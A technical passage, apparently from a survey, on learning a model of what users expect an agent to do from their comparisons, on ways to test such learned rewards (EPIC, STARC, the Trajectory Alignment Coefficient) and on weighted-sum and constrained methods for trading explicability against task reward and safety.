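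In Lang and Forré's model, behaviour $\tau$ has feature strengths $f_i(\tau)$, the person believes them to be $b_i(\tau)$, and $w_i$ is how much the person values feature $i$. The true value of the behaviour and the feedback the person gives are then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_i f_i(\tau)\, w_i, \qquad G_{\text{feedback}}(\tau) = \sum_i b_i(\tau)\, w_i.$$

The program knows both the true feature strengths and those the person believed they saw, and it looks for weights that reproduce the feedback. Several sets of weights may do so, which leaves ambiguity wherever they give a behaviour different true values. This ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in the examples.

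In one example, a person evaluates four pieces of computer code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but the evaluator doesn't notice it. The feedback therefore contains no information about vulnerabilities, and a program could fit it perfectly while rewarding vulnerable code. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one. People don't have to judge every example correctly, as long as they sometimes recognise each feature that matters and the program has accurate information about when they don't.

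The same framework covers the constant on every step. If the features count how often each step occurs, they sum to the length of the clip. Lang and Forré show that comparisons, unlike numerical ratings, leave an unknown constant, which is harmless if this sum is the same for all examples and all behaviour. The guarantee no longer holds when the sum varies, as it does when episodes differ in length.

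Their results are purely theoretical and rely on the strong assumption that the program knows what people believe. They relax this assumption by allowing any model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the covering model, the program can use that model in place of the true one. But making a model more flexible can add ambiguity and never removes it. In one example, a hand moves around a small grid and can press a button, and the person treats mirrored or rotated situations as equivalent. The program can recover the person's values with a model that builds in this symmetry, but not with one that allows a different reward for each mirrored situation. Designers of explicable agents could make the same kind of assumption, for instance that a user who expects a drone to pass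 a tree at a certain distance on the left expects the same on the right.

Lang and Forré also sketch how to build a covering model from a large pretrained AI model. One copy would process the full behaviour, and another would process what the person saw, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. The program would fit a reward to the human-like copy's internal representations, then apply it to those of the fully informed copy. They call the human-like copy the most speculative part, because a model that writes like a person may not represent things internally as people do.

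For explicability, the last step should usually be different. Lang and Forré want to know what people would value if they saw everything, so they have to correct for mistaken impressions. An explicable agent has to look right to a person who will keep those impressions. If a watcher can't see that the drone is tilting, the tilt shouldn't affect the drone's score, and the simplest solution is to leave tilt out of the learned model's inputs. Gong and Zhang similarly say that when the user can't observe all of the state or action, only the observable part counts. The program needs a correction when the people who give feedback see something different from what the eventual user will see. If they watch a video in which the drone's curve looks straight, but the user will stand underneath the drone, the program should treat "expected" as a judgement about a straight flight and score the curve as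 the user will see it.

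## Testing the learned model on users

Designers can't look up a real user's true $u_H$, so they have to judge the learned model by its predictions. The easiest test reuses comparisons users have already answered, while the one that takes the most work requires a trained policy and new people to watch it.

### Held-out comparisons

Designers can set aside some of the users' answers before training and count how many the learned model predicts correctly. All clips from one trajectory should go in either the training set or the test set, because asking users about two overlapping clips of one flight is nearly the same as asking the same question twice. If the agent will serve people who gave no feedback, designers should set aside all the answers of some users.

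Guessing gets 50% of answers right. The highest score any model could reach depends on how often users give the same answer when they see a pair again. Suppose they do so 85% of the time, and the model correctly predicts 80% of the held-out answers. The table compares perfectly consistent users with two ways users could be 85% consistent.

| How users answer | Best possible accuracy | What 80% accuracy means |
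|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | 100% | Right on 80% of pairs |
| Waver equally on all pairs | 92% | Right about the usual answer on 86% of pairs |
| Toss a coin on 30% of pairs, never waver on the rest | 85% | Right on 93% of the pairs with a settled answer |

In the second row, users give their usual answer to any pair with probability $q$. Two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one, so $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.85$ and $q$ is about 0.92. If the model predicts the usual answer on a share $m$ of the pairs, its accuracy is $0.92m + 0.08(1-m)$, which is 80% when $m$ is 0.86. In the third row, the coin tosses contribute 15 points whatever the model predicts, and the other 65 points come from the 70% of pairs with a settled answer.

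With other mixtures of firm and shaky answers, the best possible accuracy is between 85% and 92%, so a model can score above the repeat rate without anything being wrong. This assumes that users answer afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, the repeat rate will be too high, and the model will look worse than it is.

Accuracy also depends only on which clip gets the higher total, so it stays the same if all the model's values are doubled. The cross-entropy loss on held-out answers can reveal this doubling. When the user in the ice-and-sand task compares "sand, arrives" with "ice, arrives", the loss averages 0.41 per answer with the correct values and 0.54 with the doubled ones. Designers should report both accuracy and loss.

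It also helps to compare the learned model with simple baselines, such as a rule that the shorter route is always more expected, or a model trained on the same users' preferences. If the preference model predicts answers about expectations equally well, the users either want what they expect or did not distinguish the two questions. Gong and Zhang report neither a held-out accuracy nor a repeat rate, so we don't know how well their surrogate predicted even the people who trained it.

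A good result on held-out pairs holds only for behaviour like that in the pairs. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that an agent optimising a learned reward necessarily moves away from the data on which designers tested that reward.

### Rankings of whole trajectories

Designers can also ask a user to put whole trajectories in order, from most to least expected, and compare this with the order of their total rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for such comparisons:

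$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example about preferences, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

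Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs minus one, so 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of 83%. The coefficient is better suited to explicability because it uses whole trajectories, which differ in length. A constant error on every step can therefore show up in a ranking of complete flights, but not in a ranking of clips of equal length. For example, an extra 0.5 per step adds 15 points to a detour of 30 steps but only 10 to a direct flight of 20.

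A single ranking can't show whether a user is consistent, however, so designers should have at least some users sort the 12 flights again. When choosing the flights, Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ in kind, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, a small grid game about finding food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a drone may well need more than 12.

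The coefficient has helped people choose and write reward functions. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time unaided and 93% with the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it involved no human judgement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 148 pairs that one of the researchers had judged. Practitioners adjusted the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and the test was one-sided.

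They also turned a smoothed version of the coefficient into a training loss and proved that, in the limit, random mistakes in the answers don't change its best solution. This loss is less attractive for $u_H$ than for preferences because, in that limit, every function that orders the pairs correctly has the same loss, whether or not it matches the user's probabilities. Designers who train on the coefficient also need fresh rankings to test the result.

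It is not obvious how high the coefficient must be for the model to pass. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports coefficients for rewards learned by one method, PEBBLE, of 0.88 in a simulated running task and 0.35 in a simulated humanoid standing task. Both figures measure agreement with the simulator's known reward.

### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, designers can compare the learned function with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping from both rewards, then computes their correlation $\rho$ over a sample of steps, and converts it into

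$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The STARC family of distances, from the paper of the same name, also removes differences that average to zero over the next states that actually occur.

The average $\bar u$, which is the most that Gong and Zhang's network could learn, is therefore at STARC distance 0 from $u_H$. That holds only for the current dynamics, so designers have to recompute the distance when the dynamics change. EPIC doesn't use the true dynamics, so the EPIC distance would generally be nonzero even before the change.

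Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of true reward when an agent optimises the wrong reward function. They also argue that EPIC gives neither bound when the loss is measured the way they think it should be. Gleave and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound that applies only to optimal policies.

Neither kind of guarantee covers an error in scale, since scale doesn't affect either distance. But scale matters once the agent adds $u_H$ to the engineered reward, so it makes sense to compute the distance between the combined rewards instead.

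EPIC also depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. When the steps came from an expert agent, which never went near that spot, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005. It rose to 0.397 with a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

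| Measure | Needs a true reward? | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No | Size of differences; behaviour missing from the pairs |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No, a user's ranking is enough | Size of differences; behaviour missing from the ranking |
| EPIC | Yes | Scale; true dynamics; steps missing from the sample |
| STARC | Yes | Scale; differences that matter only under other dynamics |

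In practice, only *synthetic users*, programs that answer comparisons according to beliefs the researchers wrote, supply a true $u_H$. Gong and Zhang used them in four navigation tasks, but they scored the resulting policies and did not report a distance between rewards. Several of the scores are above 90, although an explicability score as they define it can't exceed 0. The scores are close to the task returns, so they may include the task reward. Synthetic users are useful for finding bugs and estimating how many answers a method needs, but they can't show whether real people answer as the researchers assumed.

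Distances are still somewhat useful with real users. Designers can train two models on separate halves of one user's answers and measure how far apart they are. If the distance is 0.4, at least one model must be 0.2 or more from the true reward, because the distance between the models can't exceed the sum of their distances to the true reward. A small distance is weaker evidence of accuracy, since both models may have made the same mistake, for instance because a question was badly worded.

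### Asking new people to judge the policy

The most informative test is to train an agent on the learned model and show its behaviour to people who gave no training data. These people should know what the eventual user will know, and they should rate how surprising the behaviour is rather than how good it is. Because a rating of 7 out of 10 means little without a comparison, they should also rate an agent trained on the engineered reward alone, with the two agents' behaviour shown in random order and without labels.

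Some of the test situations should call for behaviour unlike that in the training pairs. If all the pairs showed a drone crossing open ground, the test could have it land on a roof or wait for another drone to pass. An easier first step is to collect new comparisons of the trained agent's behaviour and measure how far the model's accuracy on them falls below its accuracy on the old held-out pairs. A large drop suggests that the agent has learned behaviour that the model overrates.

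If users rate the agent's behaviour badly, the model may be wrong or the agent may have failed to optimise it. Designers can check by using the model to score both the agent's behaviour and a trajectory that people found highly expected. If the trajectory gets the higher total, policy training is at least partly at fault. If the agent's behaviour does, the model's ranking differs from people's.

Users can also give an agent good ratings when its learned model is wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that should prefer A to B to C but has learned to prefer A to C to B. It behaves perfectly while A is available, but chooses C, the worst option, when A is not. They also tested two rewards that were each learned alongside a policy. Those policies did well in the training maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gong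 and Zhang's loop also learns the policy and $u_H$ together, so anyone who plans to reuse the learned model for a new agent should test it by training a policy from scratch.

### Do cheap scores predict good policies?

Testing policies on people is slow, so designers would like to choose between candidate models using a score that is quick to compute. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found that such scores can be badly misleading for a different kind of human model, programs that play the humans in a simulator while a robot learns.

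The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object. Some followed fixed rules and others learned from recordings of people. Two of the driving models accelerated at random. The researchers measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled the recordings, then trained a robot policy with each model as its partner. They tested every policy with a second set of models, fitted to separate recordings, and averaged each policy's reward across that set.

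For each measure of resemblance, they took the model that scored best and calculated its regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{selected}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $R$ is the average reward of the policy trained with that model. Regret is 0 if the selected model trained the best policy and 1 if it trained the worst. Most of the measures need trajectories in compressed form. The first three rows below use principal component analysis, which summarises each trajectory in a few numbers.

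| Measure used to select the model | Driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (overall difference from human data) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Coverage (how much of the human variety the model reproduces) | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Density (how closely the model's behaviour clusters around human behaviour) | 0.01, but 0.85 in one setting | 0.07 |
| Average divergence over features such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |

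No measure worked consistently across both tasks and all ways of representing the data. Even density, which looks like the exception, had a regret between 0.44 and 0.61 in most settings when the researchers compressed the driving data with a neural network.

Human-like partners weren't always the best to train with either. The three driving models learned from data crashed in 45% to 63% of runs, yet policies trained with some of them did better than policies trained with realistic rule-based models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult partners make a policy more robust, as long as their behaviour retains some structure. The two random models crashed even more often, and policies trained with them did poorly.

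The study was limited to simulation, and the final test included the erratic models, which gave an advantage to policies that cope with erratic partners. With only six or eight models per task and three training runs for each, a few unusual results could change the regrets a lot. The "random choice" baseline is the average regret of the measures, so it doesn't show how well a randomly chosen model would have done.

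The benefit of unrealistic partners probably doesn't carry over to explicability. A robot can learn from a partner that behaves strangely, but an agent tries to maximise its surrogate reward, including any errors in it. The warning about selection still applies, because a model with 84% held-out accuracy may train a less explicable agent than one with 80% if the agent can exploit the more accurate model's mistakes. The equivalent study would train several surrogates, train a policy on each, and check whether held-out accuracy predicts which policy new people find least surprising.

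### How many raters, and when to test again

In Gong and Zhang's driving study, 11 new people rated three policies from 1 to 10. The explicable policy averaged 7.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4. A 95% confidence interval for its mean is

$$7.6 \pm 2.23 \times \frac{2.4}{\sqrt{11}} = 7.6 \pm 1.6,$$

or 6.0 to 9.2, where 2.23 is the standard multiplier for 11 raters. The policy trained only on users' answers averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the ratings are independent, the interval for the difference is

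$$1.7 \pm 2.09 \times \sqrt{\frac{2.4^2 + 2.2^2}{11}} = 1.7 \pm 2.0.$$

The interval runs from −0.3 to 3.7, so the two policies could be equally good. The policy trained on the engineered reward alone averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.3, and the interval for that comparison is 0.5 to 4.7. Gong and Zhang's own test found a significant difference among the three policies (p = 0.037), which is compatible with both results.

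Everyone rated all three policies, so a better analysis would use the differences between each person's ratings. If the correlation between a person's two ratings were 0.5, the first interval would shrink to between 0.2 and 3.2. Gong and Zhang don't report the correlation, and their test treated the 33 ratings as independent.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many raters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7, designers would need roughly 30 people per policy in separate groups, or about 17 who rate both policies if the correlation between each person's two ratings is 0.5. More raters don't make up for too few situations, because even a thousand people's ratings of the same clip show only how people see that clip.

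The cheaper tests have the same problem. If the model predicts 80 of 100 held-out answers, the interval is 71% to 87%, and it is wider if the answers come from only a few people. If users repeat 17 of 20 answers, the interval for their true repeat rate is 64% to 95%, which is too wide to show how accurate the model could be.

Designers should test again whenever the agent's dynamics, policy or audience changes, and also from time to time, since users' expectations may shift as they watch. For a short check, they can show earlier users 50 of their old pairs. Suppose these users used to repeat 85% of their answers and now repeat only 33 of the 50 (66%, with an interval of 52% to 78%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain that drop, provided that the designers measured the 85% on enough pairs.

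## Choosing behaviour with the learned model

An agent with a well-tested surrogate reward still has to decide how much task performance to give up for behaviour that users expect. Researchers at Arizona State have tried two approaches. One adds a weighted $u_H$ to the engineered reward. The other maximises $u_H$ within limits on how badly the agent may do at its task and how much risk it may take.

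### Adding the two rewards

Gong and Zhang maximise the expected task return plus $\lambda$ times the explicability score, where the *reconciliation weight* $\lambda$ sets how much explicability counts. Written out step by step, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[ r_A + \lambda\big(u_H + H_{T_A} + H_\pi\big)\Big].$$

The two new terms are *entropies*, and they come from the half of the KL divergence that describes the agent's own behaviour. The entropy of a set of probabilities is $-\sum p \log p$, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin. The *policy entropy* $H_\pi$ is higher when the agent varies its actions in a given state. The *environment entropy* $H_{T_A}$ is higher when the result of an action is harder to predict.

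Without the policy entropy, an agent that tries to match a whole distribution would always take the best road, even if the user expects some variety. The environment entropy cancels a penalty for randomness that the user already expects. Suppose a road works half the time and the user knows this. Both outcomes then have a log-probability of −0.69, so $u_H$ penalises the agent by 0.69 whichever one occurs. The environment entropy adds the 0.69 back. Gong and Zhang explain this term differently. Their intuition is that where chance matters more than the agent's choices, the agent is more likely to end up doing what the user expects even if its policy is different.

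In the ice-and-sand example, suppose that arriving is worth 10 points and $\lambda$ is 1. The user still expects the agent to take the sand 80% of the time, and believes that the sand works 90% of the time and the ice 60%. The ice actually works 95% of the time. The table shows each road's value, excluding policy entropy, for two versions of the sand.

| | Sand, really works 50% | Sand, really works 90% | Ice, really works 95% |
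|---|---|---|---|
| Expected task reward | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Average $u_H$ | −1.4 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Environment entropy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Because of the policy entropy, the best policy's odds of choosing one option over another are $e$ raised to the gap between their totals. When the sand works half the time, the ice is ahead by 3.3, and $e^{3.3}$ is about 27, so the policy takes the ice in about 96% of runs. When the sand works 90% of the time, the sand is ahead by 1.2, and the share of runs on the ice falls to about 23%. The user's expectations are the same in both cases, but the agent follows them when that means losing half a point and mostly ignores them when it means losing 4.5.

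Where the agent draws this line depends on $\lambda$. With the sand at 50%, the best policies are:

| $\lambda$ | Runs on the ice | Average task return | Explicability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 9.3 | −1.74 |
| 2 | 74% | 8.3 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 57% | 7.6 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 32% | 6.4 | −0.49 |
| Explicability alone | 23% | 6.0 | −0.47 |

A designer can't tell from a $\lambda$ of 2 alone that the agent will lose more than a point of return. The $\lambda$ needed for a given behaviour also depends on the units of the task reward. If arriving were worth 100 points instead of 10, the designer would need a $\lambda$ of 10 to get the behaviour in the first row. So a designer can't rely on a weight that worked well in one task to choose the weight for another, unless the two use comparable rewards.

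The terms inside the brackets have a second problem of scale. The environment entropy cancels the penalty for a foreseen gamble only if $u_H$ is a sum of log-probabilities. If the learned values are half their correct size, the penalty is 0.35 but the entropy term adds 0.69, so the road's unpredictability becomes a reason for the agent to choose it. Gong and Zhang clip and normalise the learned rewards, which makes such an error likely. They also fit their dynamics model by minimising squared prediction error. This trains the model to predict the average next state but doesn't by itself teach it how widely next states vary, which the environment entropy depends on.

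### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang tested the weighted sum on four tasks, each with a small map and a simulated user who answered based on false beliefs about the dynamics. The agent controlled its speed and direction, and random noise disturbed every move. In the first two tasks, the shortest path to the goal runs close to a pit. The user thinks the agent moves unsteadily near the pit, but it moves equally well everywhere. The last two tasks are the two versions of the ice-and-sand task.

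They compared their agent with three others:

- Soft Actor-Critic, trained on the engineered reward alone.
- The comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues, trained on the user's answers about expectations and nothing else.
- *Policy shaping*, which trains one policy on each source and multiplies their action probabilities.

Each cell below gives the average task return over 100 runs, then the explicability score as printed in the paper.

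| Task | Weighted sum | Task reward only | Comparisons only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first map | 95.53 / 94.87 | 97.46 / 92.57 | 74.51 / 73.01 | 93.91 / 89.17 |
| Pit, second map | 94.07 / 92.10 | 95.65 / 91.00 | 23.28 / 20.94 | 95.55 / 90.66 |
| Sand traps the agent | 96.80 / 94.72 | 94.47 / 91.88 | −50.76 / −50.79 | −178.76 / −181.46 |
| Sand slows the agent | 92.37 / 92.17 | 93.27 / 90.77 | 26.52 / 26.49 | 90.11 / 90.11 |

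The behaviour behind these figures is the most convincing part of the study. On the pit maps, the agent trained on task reward took the shortest path, while the weighted-sum agent went round the pit. Gong and Zhang present this detour as new behaviour that matches neither the agent's optimum nor the user's expectation. On the other two maps, the weighted-sum agent took the ice when the sand would have trapped it, but took the sand when it would only have slowed it down. This switch, also seen in the worked example, lowered its return by 0.9 points compared with the agent trained on task reward alone.

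The explicability scores are harder to use because most are above the maximum of 0, possibly because they include the task return. Subtracting the return leaves a number at or below zero in all 16 cells. On the first map, for example, the weighted-sum agent gets −0.66 and the agent trained on task reward gets −4.89. If the scores do include the return, the weighted sum still beats the task reward alone on every map. Gong and Zhang also claim that it has the best explicability score on every map, but on both sand maps the agent trained only on comparisons would score −0.03, well above the weighted sum. This interpretation may be wrong, since it gives policy shaping a perfect 0.00 on the last map, which is hard to believe for a noisy task.

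On the map where sand traps the agent, the weighted-sum agent earned more task reward than the agent trained only on task reward. An agent that fully optimised task reward would have earned at least as much, so the task-only agent's training probably fell short. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table may therefore be partly due to chance in training.

Two of the baselines were at a disadvantage. The agent trained on comparisons had no access to the task reward, and Gong and Zhang attribute its poor results to the difficulty of learning from comparisons when rewards are rare or delayed. Their plots of the learned $u_H$ show considerable uncertainty. They conclude that the function is a poor guide for policy search by itself but works well when added to the engineered reward.

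Policy shaping failed badly when the two sources disagreed. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and the other with 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying and normalising them gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent chooses at random. Giving the first policy more weight by squaring it before multiplying would break the tie, giving 0.1 and 0.9, although Gong and Zhang say that the tie occurs whatever the weight. They acknowledge in the supplement that such a weight might be possible, but they tuned a weight only for their own method. A more basic weakness of policy shaping is that action probabilities don't show how much worse one action is than another. A road that is slightly worse and a road that ends in a trap can get the same low probability.

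In a further run where the simulated users had correct beliefs, the weighted-sum agent behaved like the one trained on task reward, and perhaps learned slightly faster. This is a useful check, since an agent shouldn't give up task reward for explicability when the user already expects the right behaviour.

Gong and Zhang tuned the weight $\lambda$ by hand for each map, to values between 2.0 and 2.8 that they say they chose to show how the behaviour differs from the baselines'. They also tried values from 0 to 3. Low values gave behaviour close to that of the agent trained on task reward, and high values moved it towards the user's expectation. The experiments therefore show that each map has a weight that gives sensible behaviour, but not that a designer could find it without looking at the results first. Gong and Zhang leave automatic tuning to future work. They also mention letting the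 weight vary with the state, so that a drone might follow expectations over open ground but not next to a building.

### Braking on sleet

Gong and Zhang ran their driving study with real people. When the car in front slowed suddenly on a sleety motorway, the simulated car could accelerate, brake, do nothing, steer left or steer right. Braking works badly on sleet, but 12 of the 14 people whose answers trained the models expected it to work.

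The "engineered" reward also came from these participants. They rated the importance of four factors from 1 to 5, and the reward was a weighted sum based on their average ratings: 4.57 for distance to the car in front, 3.78 for keeping to the lane, 3.42 for average speed and 3.28 for speed relative to nearby cars. In most applications, the designers would write this reward. Because the users supplied it here, the conflict in this study comes from what they believed about the brakes, not from a difference between their aims and the designers'.

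Eleven new people, who knew about the sleet, then rated the behaviour of three agents from 1 to 10:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average rating | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 2$ | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Task reward only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Comparisons only | Brakes and stays in its lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The weighted-sum agent combined the two behaviours sensibly. It earned 11.0 points, compared with 11.9 for the agent trained on task reward, and it avoided the last agent's near-collision. The ratings are weaker evidence because there were only 11 raters and the significance test treated their 33 ratings as independent.

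It is also unclear what the ratings measured. The raters scored how good the behaviour was rather than how expected it was, and Gong and Zhang call the winner the "most preferable". People might like a car that slows down and gets out of the way for being cautious, whether or not they expected it. The raters scored the immediate lane change low, although the reward built from the importance ratings favours it, and Gong and Zhang infer that they also trusted the brakes too much. But the importance ratings came from the first group, so the raters may have had other priorities, or disliked a sudden swerve on a slippery road.

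### Setting a limit instead of a weight

With a weighted sum, the agent will accept any loss of task return if explicability rises enough. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, illustrate the danger with a robot handing over a box. The person expects the robot to put the box at a nearby spot, next to a cup. This is safe when the cup is empty, but when it is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full. A robot that puts too much weight on the person's expectations will put the box there either way.

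Their method assumes that the agent already has the user's model, written as a second Markov decision process with its own dynamics, reward and discount factor. They also assume that the user is rational, so the behaviour with the highest return in the user's model is the most expected. The agent then looks for

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\text{user}}(s) \quad\text{such that}\quad V^{\pi}_{\text{agent}}(s) \ge \delta\, V^{*}_{\text{agent}}(s) \ \text{ in every state } s.$$

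$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, in the user's model or the agent's, and $V^*$ is the best possible return. The designers choose $\delta$, a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\delta = 0.8$, the agent may give up as much as a fifth of the best possible return. The condition applies in every state so that it holds throughout a run, not just at the start.

For ice and sand, always taking the ice earns 9.5, so the agent needs at least 7.6. If the sand road gets the agent there only half the time, taking it earns 5 and is ruled out, however strongly the user expects it. At 90% it earns 9 and is allowed. Under the user's model, with the same 10 points for arriving, the sand earns 9 and the ice 6, so the agent takes the sand. The method considers only policies that always do the same thing in the same state, so the agent never splits its runs between the roads,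 unlike with the weighted sum.

The designers can explain a limit like this to someone who has never seen the algorithm, which is an advantage over $\lambda$. But the rule doesn't work if returns are negative. If the best possible return is −10, the limit is 0.8 times that, or −8, and even the best policy falls below it. The rule also assumes that unsafe behaviour earns a low return, which is true only if the engineered reward penalises every danger heavily enough.

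Finding the policy is the hard part. On a 7×7 map with four moves in each cell, there are $4^{49}$ policies, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Hanni and colleagues reduce the search in two steps:

1. They remove every action that would break the limit even if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. No acceptable policy can contain such an action. Many bad policies survive this step, because small sacrifices add up. If the best return is 100 and each of two detours costs 15, either one leaves 85, but both together leave 70.
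2. They start from the agent's own best policy and change one action at a time, always to an action that is no better for the agent. When a policy breaks the limit in any state, they drop that branch of the search, since everything further down is at least as bad.

One policy can be more expected from one starting state and another from a different one, so there may be no single best policy. The search therefore returns the *Pareto set*, which contains every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats. A policy beats another if, according to the user's model, it does at least as well from every state and better from at least one. Hanni and colleagues prove that the search finds the whole set. They also offer a faster greedy search that finds one member of it, and approximate versions that group similar states and assign one action to each group. None of these methods works directly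 for a drone, because its positions and speeds are continuous.

The method also measures explicability in the user's model instead of the real environment. In that model, taking the sand is worth 9 whether the real sand works 90% of the time or never, so an agent stuck in the sand still counts as behaving as expected. $u_H$ avoids this because the agent averages it over real outcomes. Taking the sand then scores −0.55 if the sand works 90% of the time and −1.43 if it works half the time.

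### Limits with a surrogate reward

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, a method first released in 2025, combine such limits with the surrogate reward. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_{u_H}(\pi) \quad\text{such that}\quad J_{r_A}(\pi) \ge d_0 \ \text{ and } \ J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i,$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted sum of whatever its subscript names, under the true dynamics. Each $C_i$ is a separate cost for something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area. This makes the task a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard form in safe reinforcement learning, and safety no longer has to show up in the task reward.

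*Learning What Users Expect of an Agent from Their Feedback on Its Behaviour* argues that the agent needs both safety and task limits, using the example of a car joining a motorway. The car's own best plan saves energy by waiting for a large gap, but its passenger expects it to merge as fast as it can. A minimum distance to other cars would make the fast merge safe, but the car might still accelerate and brake hard to squeeze into small gaps. With a limit on energy use as well, it might speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap appears. The task limit also helps when users are too cautious, because an agent that only maximised explicability within safety limits would crawl if they expected it to.

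Hanni and colleagues drop both entropy terms. They reason that combining them with a learned $u_H$ would require yet more weights, since the terms may be on different scales. The agent then aims for the trajectories that the user finds most likely, and no longer tries to match the user's distribution. If sand works 90% of the time, an agent that maximised the full explicability score would take the ice in 15% of runs, while one that maximises $u_H$ alone always takes the sand. Always taking the sand may well suit a user who is 80% sure which road the agent *always* takes. Dropping the environment entropy is harder to defend, because the agent is again penalised for uncertain outcomes that the user foresaw. Given two roads that the user considers equally likely, it will avoid the one with the uncertain outcome even if the user's beliefs about both are correct.

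### How the agent stays within the limits

To train the policy, Hanni and colleagues adapt *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps and checks the limits at each one. Let $x$ be the proposed change to the policy's parameters. For a small enough $x$, straight-line approximations predict its effects:

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{such that}\quad J_{r_A} + b_0^\top x \ge d_0, \quad J_{C_1} + b_1^\top x \le d_1, \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \varepsilon.$$

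Here $g$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the gradients of the surrogate return, the task return and the safety cost. They measure how fast each quantity changes with the parameters. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the approximations are reliable only nearby. $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy.

The original algorithm has a formula for one limit. Hanni and colleagues derive one for two, by working through the four cases in which both limits restrict the step, only one of them does, or neither does. A general-purpose solver was too slow to produce solutions in a reasonable time. When the current policy meets both limits, the step is

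$$x = \tfrac{1}{\eta} H^{-1}\big(g + \nu_0 b_0 - \nu_1 b_1\big).$$

This is again a weighted sum, with $\nu_0$ as the weight on the task and $\nu_1$ as the weight on safety, but the program calculates both weights from the limits at every step. A limit that doesn't restrict the step gets a weight of 0. If the current policy breaks a limit, perhaps because an approximation was off, the next step leaves out explicability and reduces the violation. If the policy breaks several limits, the program combines the corrections.

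Suppose the sand works half the time and the designers require an average return of 8. An agent that takes the ice in 90% of runs earns 9.05, so the limit leaves room, and the updates shift the agent towards the sand that the user expects. At 80% it earns 8.6 and can go further. If a step overshoots to 60%, the return drops to 7.7, and the next update moves the agent back towards the ice. It settles where the return is exactly 8:

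$$9.5p + 5(1-p) = 8, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent optimising a weighted sum without entropy terms could not reliably produce this mixture. It would always take the ice when $\lambda$ is below about 6.3 and always take the sand when $\lambda$ is higher.

### Two simulated tasks and a robot arm

Hanni and colleagues tested the method in two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over eight training runs. In all their experiments, including the one with a physical robot, they assumed the surrogate reward. Nobody answered comparisons, and no user judged the resulting behaviour.

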